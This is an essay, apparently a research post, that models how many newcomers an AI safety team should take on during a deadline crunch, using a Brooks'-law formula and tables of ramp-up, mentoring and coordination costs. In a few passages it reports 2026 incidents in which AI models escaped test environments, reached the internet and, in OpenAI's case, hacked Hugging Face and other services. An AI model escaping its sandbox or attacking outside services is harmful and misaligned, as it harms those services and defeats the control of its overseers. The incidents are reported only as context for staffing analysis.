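*G*(*N*) = *N*[*p*(*T* − *r*/2) − *mr*] − *kTN*(2*E* + *N* − 1).

The term *p*(*T* − *r*/2) is what one newcomer produces before the deadline, after losing half of the ramp-up time to learning. The formula then subtracts *mr*, the work that mentors give up to train that person. The difference is the same for every newcomer, so the formula multiplies it by *N*. The last term is the time that the enlarged team loses to extra coordination over *T* weeks. It contains *N* twice because newcomers coordinate with each other as well as with the incumbents, so in a large enough surge it outgrows the gain.

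All the results are calculated from assumed values. Two of those values, 0.8 and 0.25, also appear in McGill University's simulation exercise, but this is not evidence for them. The exercise gives no source for either number, and its 0.8 compares people still in training with a nominal worker.

### A 26-week crunch

Over 26 weeks, each newcomer produces 16 person-weeks of work and takes three from the mentors, which leaves 13 before coordination. With *kT* at 0.003 × 26 = 0.078, the formula becomes

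*G*(*N*) = 13*N* − 0.078*N*(59 + *N*).

The table works it out for four sizes of surge, in person-weeks.

| | 10 newcomers | 20 newcomers | 54 newcomers | 107 newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' output | 160.0 | 320.0 | 864.0 | 1,712.0 |
| Mentoring | −30.0 | −60.0 | −162.0 | −321.0 |
| Extra coordination | −53.8 | −123.2 | −476.0 | −1,385.4 |
| Net gain | 76.2 | 136.8 | 226.0 | 5.6 |

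Dividing the 13 person-weeks by 0.078 gives 166.7, and subtracting 59 leaves 107.7, so the break-even number is 107 newcomers. The gain peaks at half of 107.7, which is 53.8, so the best number is 54. With 107 newcomers, the team would have 137 members, each losing 41% of the week to coordination, and it would finish about six more person-weeks of work than the original thirty could have done alone.

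The figure of 54 is approximate. The curve is almost flat near its peak, so any number from 42 to 65 gives at least 95% of the largest gain. Gote and colleagues found a similar problem in their GitHub data. Output per person appeared highest in teams of 7 or 19 on two of their eight measures, and in teams of one on the other six. They warned that treating any specific number as the optimal team size would probably be misleading, since the curve was flat near the top and most of the variation between teams remained unexplained.

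### Why the mentor cap decides the answer

Fifty-four newcomers would need 27 mentors. The example team has ten, and using 27 of its thirty incumbents would leave only three people without newcomers to look after. The practical limit is therefore the twenty newcomers that ten mentors can take, which gives a gain of about 137 person-weeks. In the same 26 weeks, the original team would produce 780 person-weeks minus the 68 it loses to coordination, or about 712. Adding twenty newcomers makes the team 67% larger and raises its output by 19%.

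A team that stops at twenty newcomers still gets 60% of the largest possible gain, because later newcomers add less. The first adds 8.3 person-weeks, the twentieth adds 5.4 and the fifty-fourth adds almost nothing.

Bringing in more people once the mentors are free again would not help either. Someone who joins after twelve weeks can add 3.4 person-weeks, net of mentoring, but coordinating with fifty colleagues would then take 4.2. A second group of twenty would reduce the total gain by about 32 person-weeks, unless its work were separate from everyone else's.

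The surge of more than 100 Anthropic employees that Mathur describes is much larger than the cap. If 100 people joined a single team of thirty, the formula would give a gain of only 60 person-weeks, even with a mentor for every newcomer. But Anthropic is spreading its employees over several kinds of safety work. If one in three of the 119 safety staff in Glass.ai's count could mentor, as in the example, they could supervise about 80 newcomers at a time, not far below the number Anthropic is moving. The senior technical leaders among them probably need less than ten hours of help a week.

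### How much each assumption matters

The next table halves or doubles one value at a time and keeps the crunch at 26 weeks. Doubling *p* to 1.6 would make newcomers far more productive than incumbents, so the table raises it to 1 instead. The number to accept is the lower of the best number and the cap.

| Change | Best number | Mentor cap | Number to accept | Gain at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
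| None | 54 | 20 | 20 | 137 |
| *k* halved to 0.0015 | 137 | 20 | 20 | 198 |
| *k* doubled to 0.006 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 23 |
| *r* halved to 6 weeks | 79 | 20 | 20 | 215 |
| *r* doubled to 24 weeks | 4 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| *m* halved to 0.125 | 63 | 40 | 40 | 271 |
| *m* doubled to 0.5 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 46 |
| *p* raised to 1 | 79 | 20 | 20 | 217 |
| *p* halved to 0.4 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 0.5 |

Most of the favourable changes raise the gain without changing the decision. A team that halved its coordination could in theory use 137 newcomers, but ten mentors could still supervise only twenty. Lighter mentoring is the exception because each mentor could then supervise more people.

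The unfavourable changes do alter the decision. If ramp-up takes 24 weeks, or if newcomers reach only 0.4 of an incumbent's output, the team should accept almost nobody. Filling the cap would lose 19 person-weeks in the first case and 23 in the second.

Changing one value at a time also makes the answer look safer than it is, since a team that is wrong about one value may be wrong about several. Suppose *r* is 16 weeks, *p* is 0.7, *m* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.004. Each differs from the example by a third or less, but together they reduce the best number to eight and the gain to about 7 person-weeks. The heavier mentoring lowers the cap to sixteen, and a team that took in all sixteen would gain nothing. Similar changes in the team's favour (*r* of 9 weeks, *p* of 0.9, *m* of 0.2 and *k* of 0.002) raise the best number to 139 but the cap only to 25. Since surprises can lower the right number much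 more than they can raise it, an unsure team should accept fewer than twenty.

### Subtracting the cost of mistakes

The formula leaves out serious mistakes that get past review. At the cap, the gain is 6.8 person-weeks per newcomer, so the same amount of expected repair work per newcomer would cancel it. If a typical repair takes 40 person-weeks, this happens when each newcomer adds a 17% chance of such a mistake. At 5%, the total gain falls from 137 person-weeks to 97, and taking newcomers up to the cap is still the best choice.

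It isn't certain that newcomers add any such risk. *Do More Experienced Developers Introduce Fewer Bugs?* (Izquierdo-Cortázar, Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) says it is still not well understood whether less experienced developers introduce more errors. Records of who made which error can mislead, because the most experienced people often get the riskiest work. QSM research summarized in Projects@Work's *More People, More Bugs* suggests that errors may also come from team size. If size is the cause, choosing experienced newcomers will not solve the problem.

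One bad mistake can also take up far more time than the average. An error that kept 34 people busy for four weeks would cancel the whole gain from the surge, and a serious incident could plausibly be that large. According to Anthropic, its models reached the internet in July's incidents because an outside tester's evaluation environment was misconfigured, and the company was still analysing the incidents a month later. Nothing suggests that a newcomer made the mistake, but a team might give a newcomer a well-defined job like configuring a test environment.

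Some checks reduce this risk no matter who does the work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes Anthropic's new rules for outside testers. Testers must use hardened environments without internet access, monitor tests continuously and, before the real test, have the model look for flaws in the setup under close human supervision. A safety team could apply the same rules to environments that newcomers build. The checks take staff time, so the team should add that time to *m* or plan for it separately.

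### Where the model fails

With 100 existing members and the other values unchanged, the formula gives zero as the best number of newcomers. A single newcomer would contribute 13 person-weeks but add 15.6 person-weeks of coordination, on the unrealistic assumption that this person works with all 100 colleagues. The result is zero for any team of 84 or more.

Suppose instead that each newcomer coordinates with at most fifty people, roughly where the number of co-editing colleagues stopped rising in the GitHub data. Coordination takes at most 7.8 person-weeks per newcomer, leaving a gain of at least 5.2. Beyond that point, the gain per person no longer falls as more people join, so there is no best number of newcomers, and the only limits are the number of mentors and the amount of work ready to hand over. Pods have a similar effect. Twenty newcomers in ten separate pods would gain about 255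 person-weeks over 26 weeks, whether the rest of the team had twenty people or ninety. If each newcomer also had to work with ten people outside the pod, the gain would be about 224.

Another weakness is that the model values every person-week equally. At the cap, incumbents lose about 107 person-weeks to mentoring and coordination, or 15% of what they would otherwise have produced. The newcomers do about 244 person-weeks of work, net of their own coordination time. If a week of an incumbent's work is worth more than 2.3 weeks of a newcomer's, the surge does harm. That could easily be true if the mentors are the only people who can interpret a strange result and the newcomers are rerunning familiar tests. It is much less likely if the team is short of people to review transcripts and the mentors would have been reviewing them too.

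Valuing newcomers' coordination time at their actual rate of output, however, would raise the gain at the cap from 137 person-weeks to about 166.

The assumption that all newcomers are alike matters more. In *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law*, Derek Jones mentions a possible five-to-one difference in performance between developers. Suppose half of the twenty newcomers reach 1.33 of an incumbent's output and the other half reach 0.27. Their average is still 0.8, so the formula still gives a gain of 137 person-weeks. But the team would gain 183 with only the stronger ten, because the weaker ten need as much mentoring and coordination as anyone else. In a group of twenty, anybody with a *p* below about 0.53 lowers the total. A team that can choose its newcomers may therefore do better with half as many.

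Gut and Goldman mention a measure called *effective team size*, which equals the headcount only when all members contribute the same amount. A team could compare its current effective size with its headcount. If the two are far apart, the team has little reason to expect twenty newcomers to perform alike.

The newcomers' prior knowledge also makes a large difference. The team would gain about 241 person-weeks from twenty engineers who already work at the company and have a four-week ramp-up, but about 33 from twenty who are new to both the field and the company. If errors by the second group took an expected two person-weeks per engineer, the loss would exceed the gain.

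The model also assumes that all the newcomers start on the same day without getting in each other's way. Jones thought that a project could stall when many people join at once, because each small delay holds up others who depend on the result. This is a reason to spread out the arrivals, whereas Gren's account of how groups settle after a change of membership favours one batch. If ten of the twenty newcomers started four weeks late, the gain would fall by about 21 person-weeks. Spreading them out therefore makes sense only if the team expects to lose more than that to congestion.

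### Using a team's own records

A team can replace most of the assumed values with its own. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, show how much a company can learn from records it already has. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the study used employment records, measures of output, internal messages, calendars, surveys, hiring scorecards, data on AI use and 17 long interviews. A safety team needs far less data, and could collect most of it in two weeks.

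The team should check the mentor cap first, because the cap determines the answer in the example and the team lead can check it in an afternoon by asking each possible mentor what work they could drop. The team should then check the values in the formula, starting with *k*, because the evidence for *k* is the weakest, a moderate error in it can change the decision, and the team can measure it before any newcomer arrives.

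To do this, incumbents can record for a week or two how many hours they spend coordinating with teammates. The example assumes about three and a half hours a week. With the other values unchanged, a team of thirty facing a 26-week crunch can accept its full cap of twenty newcomers if the average is below about 5.9 hours. Above that, it should accept fewer, and above about 7.3 hours, twenty newcomers would make it less productive than before. At 9.7 hours or more, it should accept nobody until it has divided up its work.

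Company-wide figures are a poor substitute. *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company's employees are also spending more time in meetings. But Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and a company can grow that much while most of its teams stay the same size. Nobody can calculate *k* from the increase in meeting time without knowing how many people each employee works with.

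The next values to check are *r* and *p*, and the best evidence comes from the last few people who joined. Their mentors can estimate what share of an incumbent's work each was doing after four, eight and twelve weeks. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time, which helps separate changes in one person's output from differences between people. A safety team could track each newcomer's finished evaluations or reviewed transcripts in the same way, if it also checks their quality. Three or four people are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to tell a ramp-up of six weeks from one of 24.

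This is worth doing before the surge because the team can't undo the mistake afterwards. If twenty newcomers arrive and turn out to need 24 weeks to ramp up, the team will be about 46 person-weeks behind after six weeks. Sending them away then would not recover the loss, and the team would also lose the 27 person-weeks they would still add by the deadline.

To estimate *m*, mentors can keep the kind of log Jones suggested when the next person joins. They should include the time they spend checking that person's work and note the subject of each entry. Gren quotes Brooks's list of what a newcomer must learn: the technology, the goals of the effort, the overall strategy and the plan of work. One incumbent can explain the goals and the plan to twenty people at once, but checking results takes about as long for the twentieth newcomer as for the first. A log from a single newcomer will therefore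 overstate how much time per person the goals and the plan take in a surge.

Past records have their own bias. Abdel-Hamid questioned whether the raw statistics of past projects are suitable for calibrating new estimates. If the last newcomers waited three weeks for access and had mentors with no time for them, their records will show a slow ramp-up that better preparation could have avoided. The team should adjust only for problems it has already fixed, not for those it intends to fix.

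## How crunch length changes the answer

A team of thirty that can accept twenty newcomers for a 26-week crunch should accept none for a 12-week one. The table repeats the worked estimate for other crunch lengths, with all other assumed values unchanged. The first three result columns are for an undivided team with a mentor cap of twenty, and gains are in person-weeks.

| Crunch length (weeks) | Best number | Number to accept | Gain from twenty newcomers | Gain from twenty in ten pods |
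|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −35 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −21 | 34 |
| 14 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 65 |
| 16 | 23 | 20 | 24 | 97 |
| 20 | 39 | 20 | 69 | 160 |
| 26 | 54 | 20 | 137 | 255 |
| 52 | 79 | 20 | 430 | 667 |

The answer changes quickly between 12 and 16 weeks because every newcomer starts with the same loss of 7.8 person-weeks. Learning loses 4.8 person-weeks of output and mentoring takes another three. Against that, each newcomer adds 0.8 person-weeks of output a week, minus the extra coordination. For the first newcomer, coordination takes 0.18 person-weeks a week and leaves 0.62, so that person makes up the loss only if the crunch lasts at least 7.8 ÷ 0.62 = 12.6 weeks. The twentieth adds 0.29 person-weeks of coordination a week and needs 15.4 weeks. The right number of newcomers therefore rises from none to the full twenty as the crunch lengthens by less than three weeks.

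Inside that range, the exact number of newcomers matters little. In a 14-week crunch, the best choice is eleven, who add 5 person-weeks, while twenty add 2. Larger errors in estimating the crunch's length are more serious. A team that takes on twenty people for an expected 16 weeks will lose 21 person-weeks instead of gaining 24 if the crunch lasts only 12 weeks.

The work lost while a newcomer gets up to speed is proportional to ramp-up time, so the crunch length needed to make up for it is too. For engineers from the same company who have a well-defined task and a four-week ramp-up, adding the first produces a net gain if the crunch lasts more than 4.2 weeks, and adding the twentieth does if it lasts more than 5.1. For engineers new to both the field and the company, who take twenty weeks to ramp up, the thresholds are 21 and almost 26 weeks.

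A very long crunch raises the gain from newcomers much more than it raises the best number to add. Going from 26 weeks to 52 triples what twenty newcomers add, but raises the best number only from 54 to 79. That number would never pass 104 however long the crunch lasted, because coordination would still limit it even once the time spent getting newcomers started became negligible.

Pods remove most of the coordination, so twenty newcomers split into ten pods break even after 7.8 weeks. A team with a two-month deadline would still gain almost nothing from them, and one bad handover would cancel that small gain.

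### Weeks lost before the first day

If newcomers arrive some time after a team asks for them, the team has to subtract that delay from the crunch length. With the example's values, each week of delay lowers the gain from twenty newcomers by 11 person-weeks. If the deadline is 26 weeks away, the team should take fewer than twenty once the delay exceeds about ten and a half weeks, and none once it exceeds about thirteen and a half.

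The most detailed evidence on such delays concerns governments. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report from LawAI, a legal research institute, examines how fast the US government could bring in AI security experts during a national emergency. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Officials who already have a clearance can wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it. Setting up accounts, computers and phones normally takes a few more weeks.

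A company can hire faster than this because most of its safety work needs no government clearance and it can make an offer as soon as it has chosen someone. But the person may have to give notice, move house or wait for a visa, so three months from request to first day seems a reasonable assumption for an outside hire. The next table assumes that delay for outside hires and two weeks for people who transfer from other teams. It shows the gain, in person-weeks, from adding twenty newcomers to an undivided team.

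| Twenty newcomers | Delay (weeks) | Ramp-up (weeks) | Deadline 12 weeks away | Deadline 26 weeks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers from the same company, well-defined tasks | 2 | 4 | 61 | 218 |
| Engineers from the same company, designing and interpreting evaluations | 2 | 12 | −31 | 114 |
| Safety researchers hired from outside | 13 | 10 | arrive too late | 16 |
| Safety researchers cleared in advance | 0 | 10 | 5 | 163 |

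The outside researchers are better at the work than most transferred engineers, but they can't start until half of the 26 weeks have passed. If the company could hire them in six weeks, their net gain would be 95 person-weeks instead of 16. Neither figure counts the time incumbents spend on interviews. Sixty candidates at five hours each would take 7.5 person-weeks of the team's time, almost half of what the slower hiring would add.

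One well-documented case of an internal transfer comes from grantmaking. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described her work at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Hundreds of people had been counting on grants from FTX's foundation, and Open Philanthropy opened an emergency call for applications. Cotra, who had worked there for about six years without making a grant, made around fifty in roughly six weeks.

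She already knew the organization and the research field, and each grant was a separate decision, so she had little to learn and few people to coordinate with. Her case is close to the first row of the table. She also said that she couldn't look into any of the grants very deeply, which later bothered her enough to change how she worked. A fast transfer could likewise leave a safety team with many finished reviews and little thought behind each.

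The last row of the table depends on preparation. LawAI suggests that agencies hire and clear experts before a crisis and leave them in their ordinary jobs on "zero-hour" status, ready to start when called. It also proposes a national reserve corps that would train together regularly, and inventories of agencies' existing expertise. An AI company could do something similar at much lower cost by keeping a list of engineers who have worked on evaluations, agreeing contracts with a few outside researchers, and arranging their access in advance.

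Training in advance would help even more than access. Suppose twenty reservists complete the first four weeks of their ramp-up during a quiet period and forget none of it. In a later 12-week crunch, they would add 52 person-weeks to the undivided team's output, whereas untrained newcomers would reduce it by 21. The training would take 20 person-weeks from the mentors and 80 from the reservists. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a crunch is and how much the reservists' usual work matters. In practice, they would forget some of what they learned, and internal tools change quickly, so a company would also have to run refreshers.

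Reservists may be unavailable when the team calls them. LawAI warns that employers may refuse to lend their experts in a crisis because the same crisis makes those experts valuable to the employers themselves. An engineer's manager inside the company might object for the same reason, so there is a case for settling priorities beforehand.

### A second group halfway through

If the mentors take a second group of twenty after week 12 of a 26-week crunch, an undivided team loses about 32 person-weeks, while a team split into ten pods gains about 62. Each pod grows from three people to five, and the extra coordination takes only 6 person-weeks. The gain depends on each pod's piece of work being large enough for four newcomers. The second group also keeps ten of the team's most experienced people mentoring for half of every week until two weeks before the deadline, when the team is likely to need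 their judgement for the final decisions.

An undivided team can use a second group of newcomers if they learn quickly. Twenty engineers with a four-week ramp-up would add 72 person-weeks over the last fourteen weeks. Newcomers with the usual twelve-week ramp-up would need to join at least 17.6 weeks before the deadline, so a second group of them starting after week 12 makes sense only in a crunch of about thirty weeks or more.

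The mentor cap therefore limits the team less as the crunch gets longer. In a 52-week crunch, a second group adds about 198 person-weeks to the 430 from the first. A third group after week 24 would add another 25, but the team would then have ninety members, and a small increase in *k* would turn that gain into a loss.

### When nobody knows the deadline

A safety team often has to make staffing decisions before it knows how long it has. Management may plan to launch in three months but delay if the tests go badly, or a competitor's release may bring the date forward.

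Adding twenty newcomers to the undivided team loses 21 person-weeks if the crunch lasts 12 weeks and gains 137 if it lasts 26. If those are the only two possible lengths, the expected gain is positive when the probability of the longer crunch is above 21 ÷ (21 + 137), or about 13%.

If every possible crunch length is longer than the ramp-up, the expected gain from a given number of newcomers depends only on the average length, because each extra week adds the same amount. For example, a 13% chance of 26 weeks and an 87% chance of 12 give an average of 13.8 weeks, which is also the length at which twenty newcomers break even. The average isn't enough when some of the possible lengths are shorter than the ramp-up, since output then depends on the square of the time.

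If the longer crunch has a probability of 13%, taking on twenty newcomers would gain the team nothing on average, while taking on ten would gain about 4 person-weeks. Twenty becomes the best number the mentors can handle only when that probability is above 24%.

This treats a person-week as equally valuable in both cases, and it probably isn't. In a short crunch the team does only its most urgent work, so losing a week may mean it never runs a test for a dangerous ability. In a long crunch, the last few person-weeks might go to repeating tests it has already run. If a person-week is worth five times as much in the short case, the probability at which twenty newcomers break even rises from 13% to 43%, and they are the best choice only above 62%. The factor of five is a guess, but a team can choose its own by asking what it would drop if it lost three weeks of one person's time, and how much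 that would matter in a short crunch and in a long one.

The team could also wait to learn how long the crunch will be. If it will know in four weeks and can bring people in just as quickly then, waiting avoids losing 21 person-weeks in the short crunch but gives up 45 in the long one. If all person-weeks are valued equally, waiting is better than adding twenty people now when the probability of the long crunch is below about 32%. Adding people now and sending them home if the crunch turns out to be short would be worse than either option. The team would have lost 28 person-weeks after four weeks, and it would recover a quarter of that by keeping them until week 12.

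The question is much easier when the work divides into pods. Twenty newcomers in pods gain the team 34 person-weeks in the short case and 255 in the long one, so the team can accept them without knowing which it faces. Preparing separable work helps protect the team against an uncertain date, and it has some value even if nobody joins.

### How long a crunch might last

Published discussion of crunch length is mostly about a larger event than one product launch. Some people in AI safety expect a final stretch of a few months to a few years in which researchers will either make very powerful AI systems safe or fail to. They have suggested preparing with drills, in which a team acts for a day or a week as if a dangerous system had just appeared. They have also suggested agreeing in advance on who decides that the final stretch has begun, because a team could otherwise spend the first weeks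 arguing about whether to start.

Others expect a much shorter crunch, with most of the safety work that counts falling between when a company finishes training its first model capable of causing a catastrophe and when it starts using that model internally. Management would press for a quick decision, because the company could lose enormous revenue and part of its lead with each day of delay. Nobody has estimated this period in weeks, but the commercial pressure suggests it would be closer to eight weeks than to 52. The example team would then have no use for ordinary newcomers, and it would have to find and train people before the model existed.

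Some people think it is worth spending months preparing to save days in a crunch, even if today's experiments are poor stand-ins for the real problem. Critics reply that poor stand-ins can do harm, because a team may enter the crunch confident of something false. This objection applies more to teaching newcomers to interpret results than to teaching them to use tools. A crunch may also have no clear start. If a company gradually assembles a dangerous system from several models and tools, it may notice the danger only after part of the available time has gone.

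Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she thinks the default path from the automation of AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence might take about 12 months. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarizes her view as "perhaps a year or less". During that time, she wants companies and society to redirect as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting against it. The plan needs a window of at least six months that people can see coming, and it fails if the change takes days or weeks. She considers even 12 months too short and would prefer to spread the transition over ten years or more.

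Cotra's six and twelve months correspond to the 26- and 52-week rows of the first table, in which the example team should accept its full cap. But the rows count from the newcomers' first day, and a company would first have to recognize what was happening and decide to act. If that took 13 of the 26 weeks, the best number of newcomers would fall from 54 to four. Cotra is sceptical of plans that require a large corporation to change course suddenly, and would rather see the share of effort spent on safety rise steadily beforehand. Her figures describe a rough window for the whole of society, so they are better for testing a staffing plan than for setting a date.

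Events in 2026 provide examples of shorter periods. In July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If that hold began after the July incident, it lasted at most about eight weeks. On September 1, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

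Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had been insisting its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic later disclosed its own pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments, and in the autumn it postponed its next model by at least six weeks.

If safety teams face crunches as short as these, most newcomers cannot help. In two weeks, even an engineer with a four-week ramp-up produces only 0.4 person-weeks of work and takes up 0.5 person-weeks of a mentor's time. In eight weeks, twenty such engineers would add 38 person-weeks to the team's output, while twenty people with a twelve-week ramp-up would reduce it by 35. The pauses are an imperfect guide, however, because their length reflects how long each company was willing to hold back training, and the safety work continued after training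 resumed.

A pause can also add more capacity than a surge of newcomers. The original thirty people produce about 27 person-weeks every week, so moving the deadline by two weeks gives them 55 more. Twenty newcomers would need a crunch of almost 19 weeks to add as much. The extra time helps only if the safety team can keep working during the pause. At first, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Safety experiments often need those abilities, so anyone who joined in the first few days might have had nothing to run. OpenAI then checked each type of work before letting it resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first.

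No team can count on getting a pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its earlier commitment to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. A company that fears falling behind a rival may keep its deadline and ask for more staff instead of pausing.

Some safety researchers have advised people outside the field not to rush into it. They would rather have much better help in five or ten years than poor help now, so they tell students to learn to do research first, for example through a good doctoral programme. The example's values partly support this advice. In a 12-week crunch, twenty engineers new to both the field and the company would reduce the undivided team's output by 59 person-weeks. In a 26-week crunch, the same engineers would add 33 person-weeks,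 but twenty trained safety researchers would add 163, about five times as much.

But the advice assumes a later crunch in which the training will be useful. Someone who begins a five-year doctorate now will miss any crunch in the next few years. Cotra forecasts that AI systems will outperform the best human experts at any computer-based task in the early 2030s, in which case the degree might be finished just in time or just too late. A fellowship of three or four months risks less time, can remove much of the ramp-up for someone who already has the engineering skills, and leaves them free to join a team within the year.

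## How AI assistance changes the answer

The 12-week ramp-up comes from studies of software teams without today's AI tools, so a 12-week crunch may no longer be too short for newcomers. AI can help them learn faster, which lowers *r*, and answer questions they would otherwise ask a mentor, which lowers *m*. But it can also raise incumbents' output more than newcomers', which lowers *p*, because *p* is a share of an incumbent's output. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also do some of the work newcomers would have done.

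The table changes *r*, *p* and *m* in turn for the example team in a 12-week crunch, and each row keeps the changes above it. The sizes of the changes are assumptions.

| Change | *r* | *p* | *m* | Best number | Mentor cap | Number to accept | Gain (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 12 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp-up time halved | 6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 57 |
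| Relative productivity halved | 6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentor load cut to 0.1 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 12 | 50 | 12 | 5 |

Halving the ramp-up adds 2.4 person-weeks to each newcomer's own output and saves 1.5 person-weeks of mentoring, so each newcomer contributes 5.7 person-weeks instead of 1.8, before subtracting coordination. This raises the best number of newcomers from zero to 50, though ten mentors can still take only 20.

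Relative productivity would fall to 0.4 if AI doubled what incumbents produce and did nothing for newcomers. The newcomers would be as useful as before, but every hour an incumbent spent on mentoring or meetings would cost the team twice as much work. Each newcomer would then bring 2.1 person-weeks, slightly less than the 2.16 that coordinating with the first one takes. Lighter mentoring makes a surge worthwhile again, but only just. (In the last two rows, a person-week therefore stands for twice as much work as before, which doesn't affect the best number.)

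With *r* at 6 and *m* at 0.25, the team should accept nobody if *p* is below about 0.41 and the full twenty if it is above about 0.56. The division of work matters as much as these values do. Twenty newcomers in ten pods would add about 40 person-weeks even with the values in the third row. The answer is also less sensitive in a longer crunch. Over 26 weeks, with the same three changes, the team should accept twenty, then twenty, then 26.

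### Faster ramp-up

The most direct figures on ramp-up come from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* compares how long new engineers at six multinational companies took to complete ten *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code). Those who used AI every day took 49 days, weekly users 73.5, monthly users 84 and non-users 91. Taken at face value, the ratio of 49 to 91 would shorten a twelve-week ramp-up to about six and a half weeks, close to the halving in the table.

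DX did not assign AI use at random, so these figures do not show that AI caused the difference. An engineer whose job is mostly coding has reason to use a coding tool every day and will also finish ten changes sooner than one who spends the first months in meetings. A new hire who waits a month for access can't do either during that month. More motivated or more skilled engineers may also have taken up AI sooner. Any of these would produce a gap between the groups even if the tools had no effect. AI may also encourage people to submit smaller changes, in which case reaching the tenth would take less work.

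*Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (Reock, 2026) updated the figures for DX with a random sample of 400 companies. Among daily AI users, the average time to the tenth merged change was 33 days, down from 39 in late 2025. The update has no comparison group of non-users, and its 33 days can't be compared with the earlier 49 because the companies are different. If the average also leaves out people who had not yet reached ten changes, it is too low. Reock acknowledges that the measure misses the quality of the changes, the rework they cause and how well new hires understand the systems they are changing, which is what takes up most of the twelve weeks in safety work.

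Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) reports something similar on the team that builds Claude Code, its coding agent. New engineers there ship real code within their first week, and people become effective much faster than they did a year earlier. But Anthropic sells the tool, and shipping code early may not mean a short ramp-up. At Microsoft, the date of a new hire's first check-in did little to predict how long the rest of the ramp-up took.

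People also need time to get the full benefit of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. The number of pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started, was up by about half after three months, and had doubled after nine. The developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

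An engineer who transfers from another team at an AI company has probably been through those nine months already. Somebody who has never worked with agents would still be learning to use them when a 12-week crunch ended. The age of the code matters too. A study by He and colleagues found a gain of 44% in repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant. A newcomer who builds a new test environment may therefore ramp up much faster with AI than one who repairs old evaluation software.

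### Fewer questions to colleagues

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Claude had become the first place they took questions that used to go to colleagues. One employee reported asking far more questions than before, 80 to 90% of them to Claude. Another depended on the team 80% less but called the remaining 20% crucial. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

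About half of the staff reported no change in how they worked with their team. The percentages are also individual impressions. People answered under their own names about their employer's product, and those with strong views on Claude may have been more likely to respond. But the models have improved a great deal since then. By June 2026, the Claude Code team had made it a norm to ask Claude about a change before asking the person who made it.

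Answering questions takes three of the ten weekly hours of mentoring assumed in the example. If AI answers 85% of them, mentors save about two and a half hours and *m* falls to 0.19. If newcomers also ask twice as many questions, the saving is closer to two hours. To reach an *m* of 0.1, mentors would also have to cut their checking from five hours to about an hour and a half. With *m* at 0.19 in the last row of the table, the best number of newcomers is five instead of twelve, and the gain is less than one person-week.

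AI can't answer some questions because nobody has written down the answers. One Anthropic engineer complained of a "cold start problem" because Claude lacked, by default, a lot of what the engineer knew about how the team's code worked. This is much the same background knowledge that Derek Jones thought took newcomers longest to pick up. A team that writes it down before a crunch helps newcomers and improves the answers they get from AI.

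Some of the staff also worried that they learned less when Claude took them straight to a solution. Somebody who debugs a problem by hand reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and understands the system better as a result. A newcomer who skips this may finish tasks quickly but still be unable to check other people's work.

### Larger gains for experienced staff

People who hire for AI safety organizations told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers were far more effective with AI tools than junior ones. Seniors recognized poorly designed code and told the AI how to correct it, while juniors often accepted its code and built on it until somebody had to rewrite it. A security engineer in Anthropic's survey said that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior engineer might, and that only someone with experience would have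 seen the problem.

Measured differences are smaller. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers (the next grade up), but these differences were not statistically significant. If newcomers gained 27% and incumbents 42%, *p* would fall from 0.8 to about 0.7, rather than to 0.4 as in the table. Managers gained the most, at 86%, probably because AI let people who had written little code contribute again. But He and colleagues compared engineers by grade, not by time on a team, and a senior engineer who transfers to a safety team is also a newcomer.

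By contrast, in most field experiments with earlier coding assistants, less experienced people benefited more, and He and colleagues cite similar results from customer support and writing. Those assistants mainly suggested the next few lines or a possible reply. Agents now write entire changes, so more of the job is judging their work, and experience helps with that.

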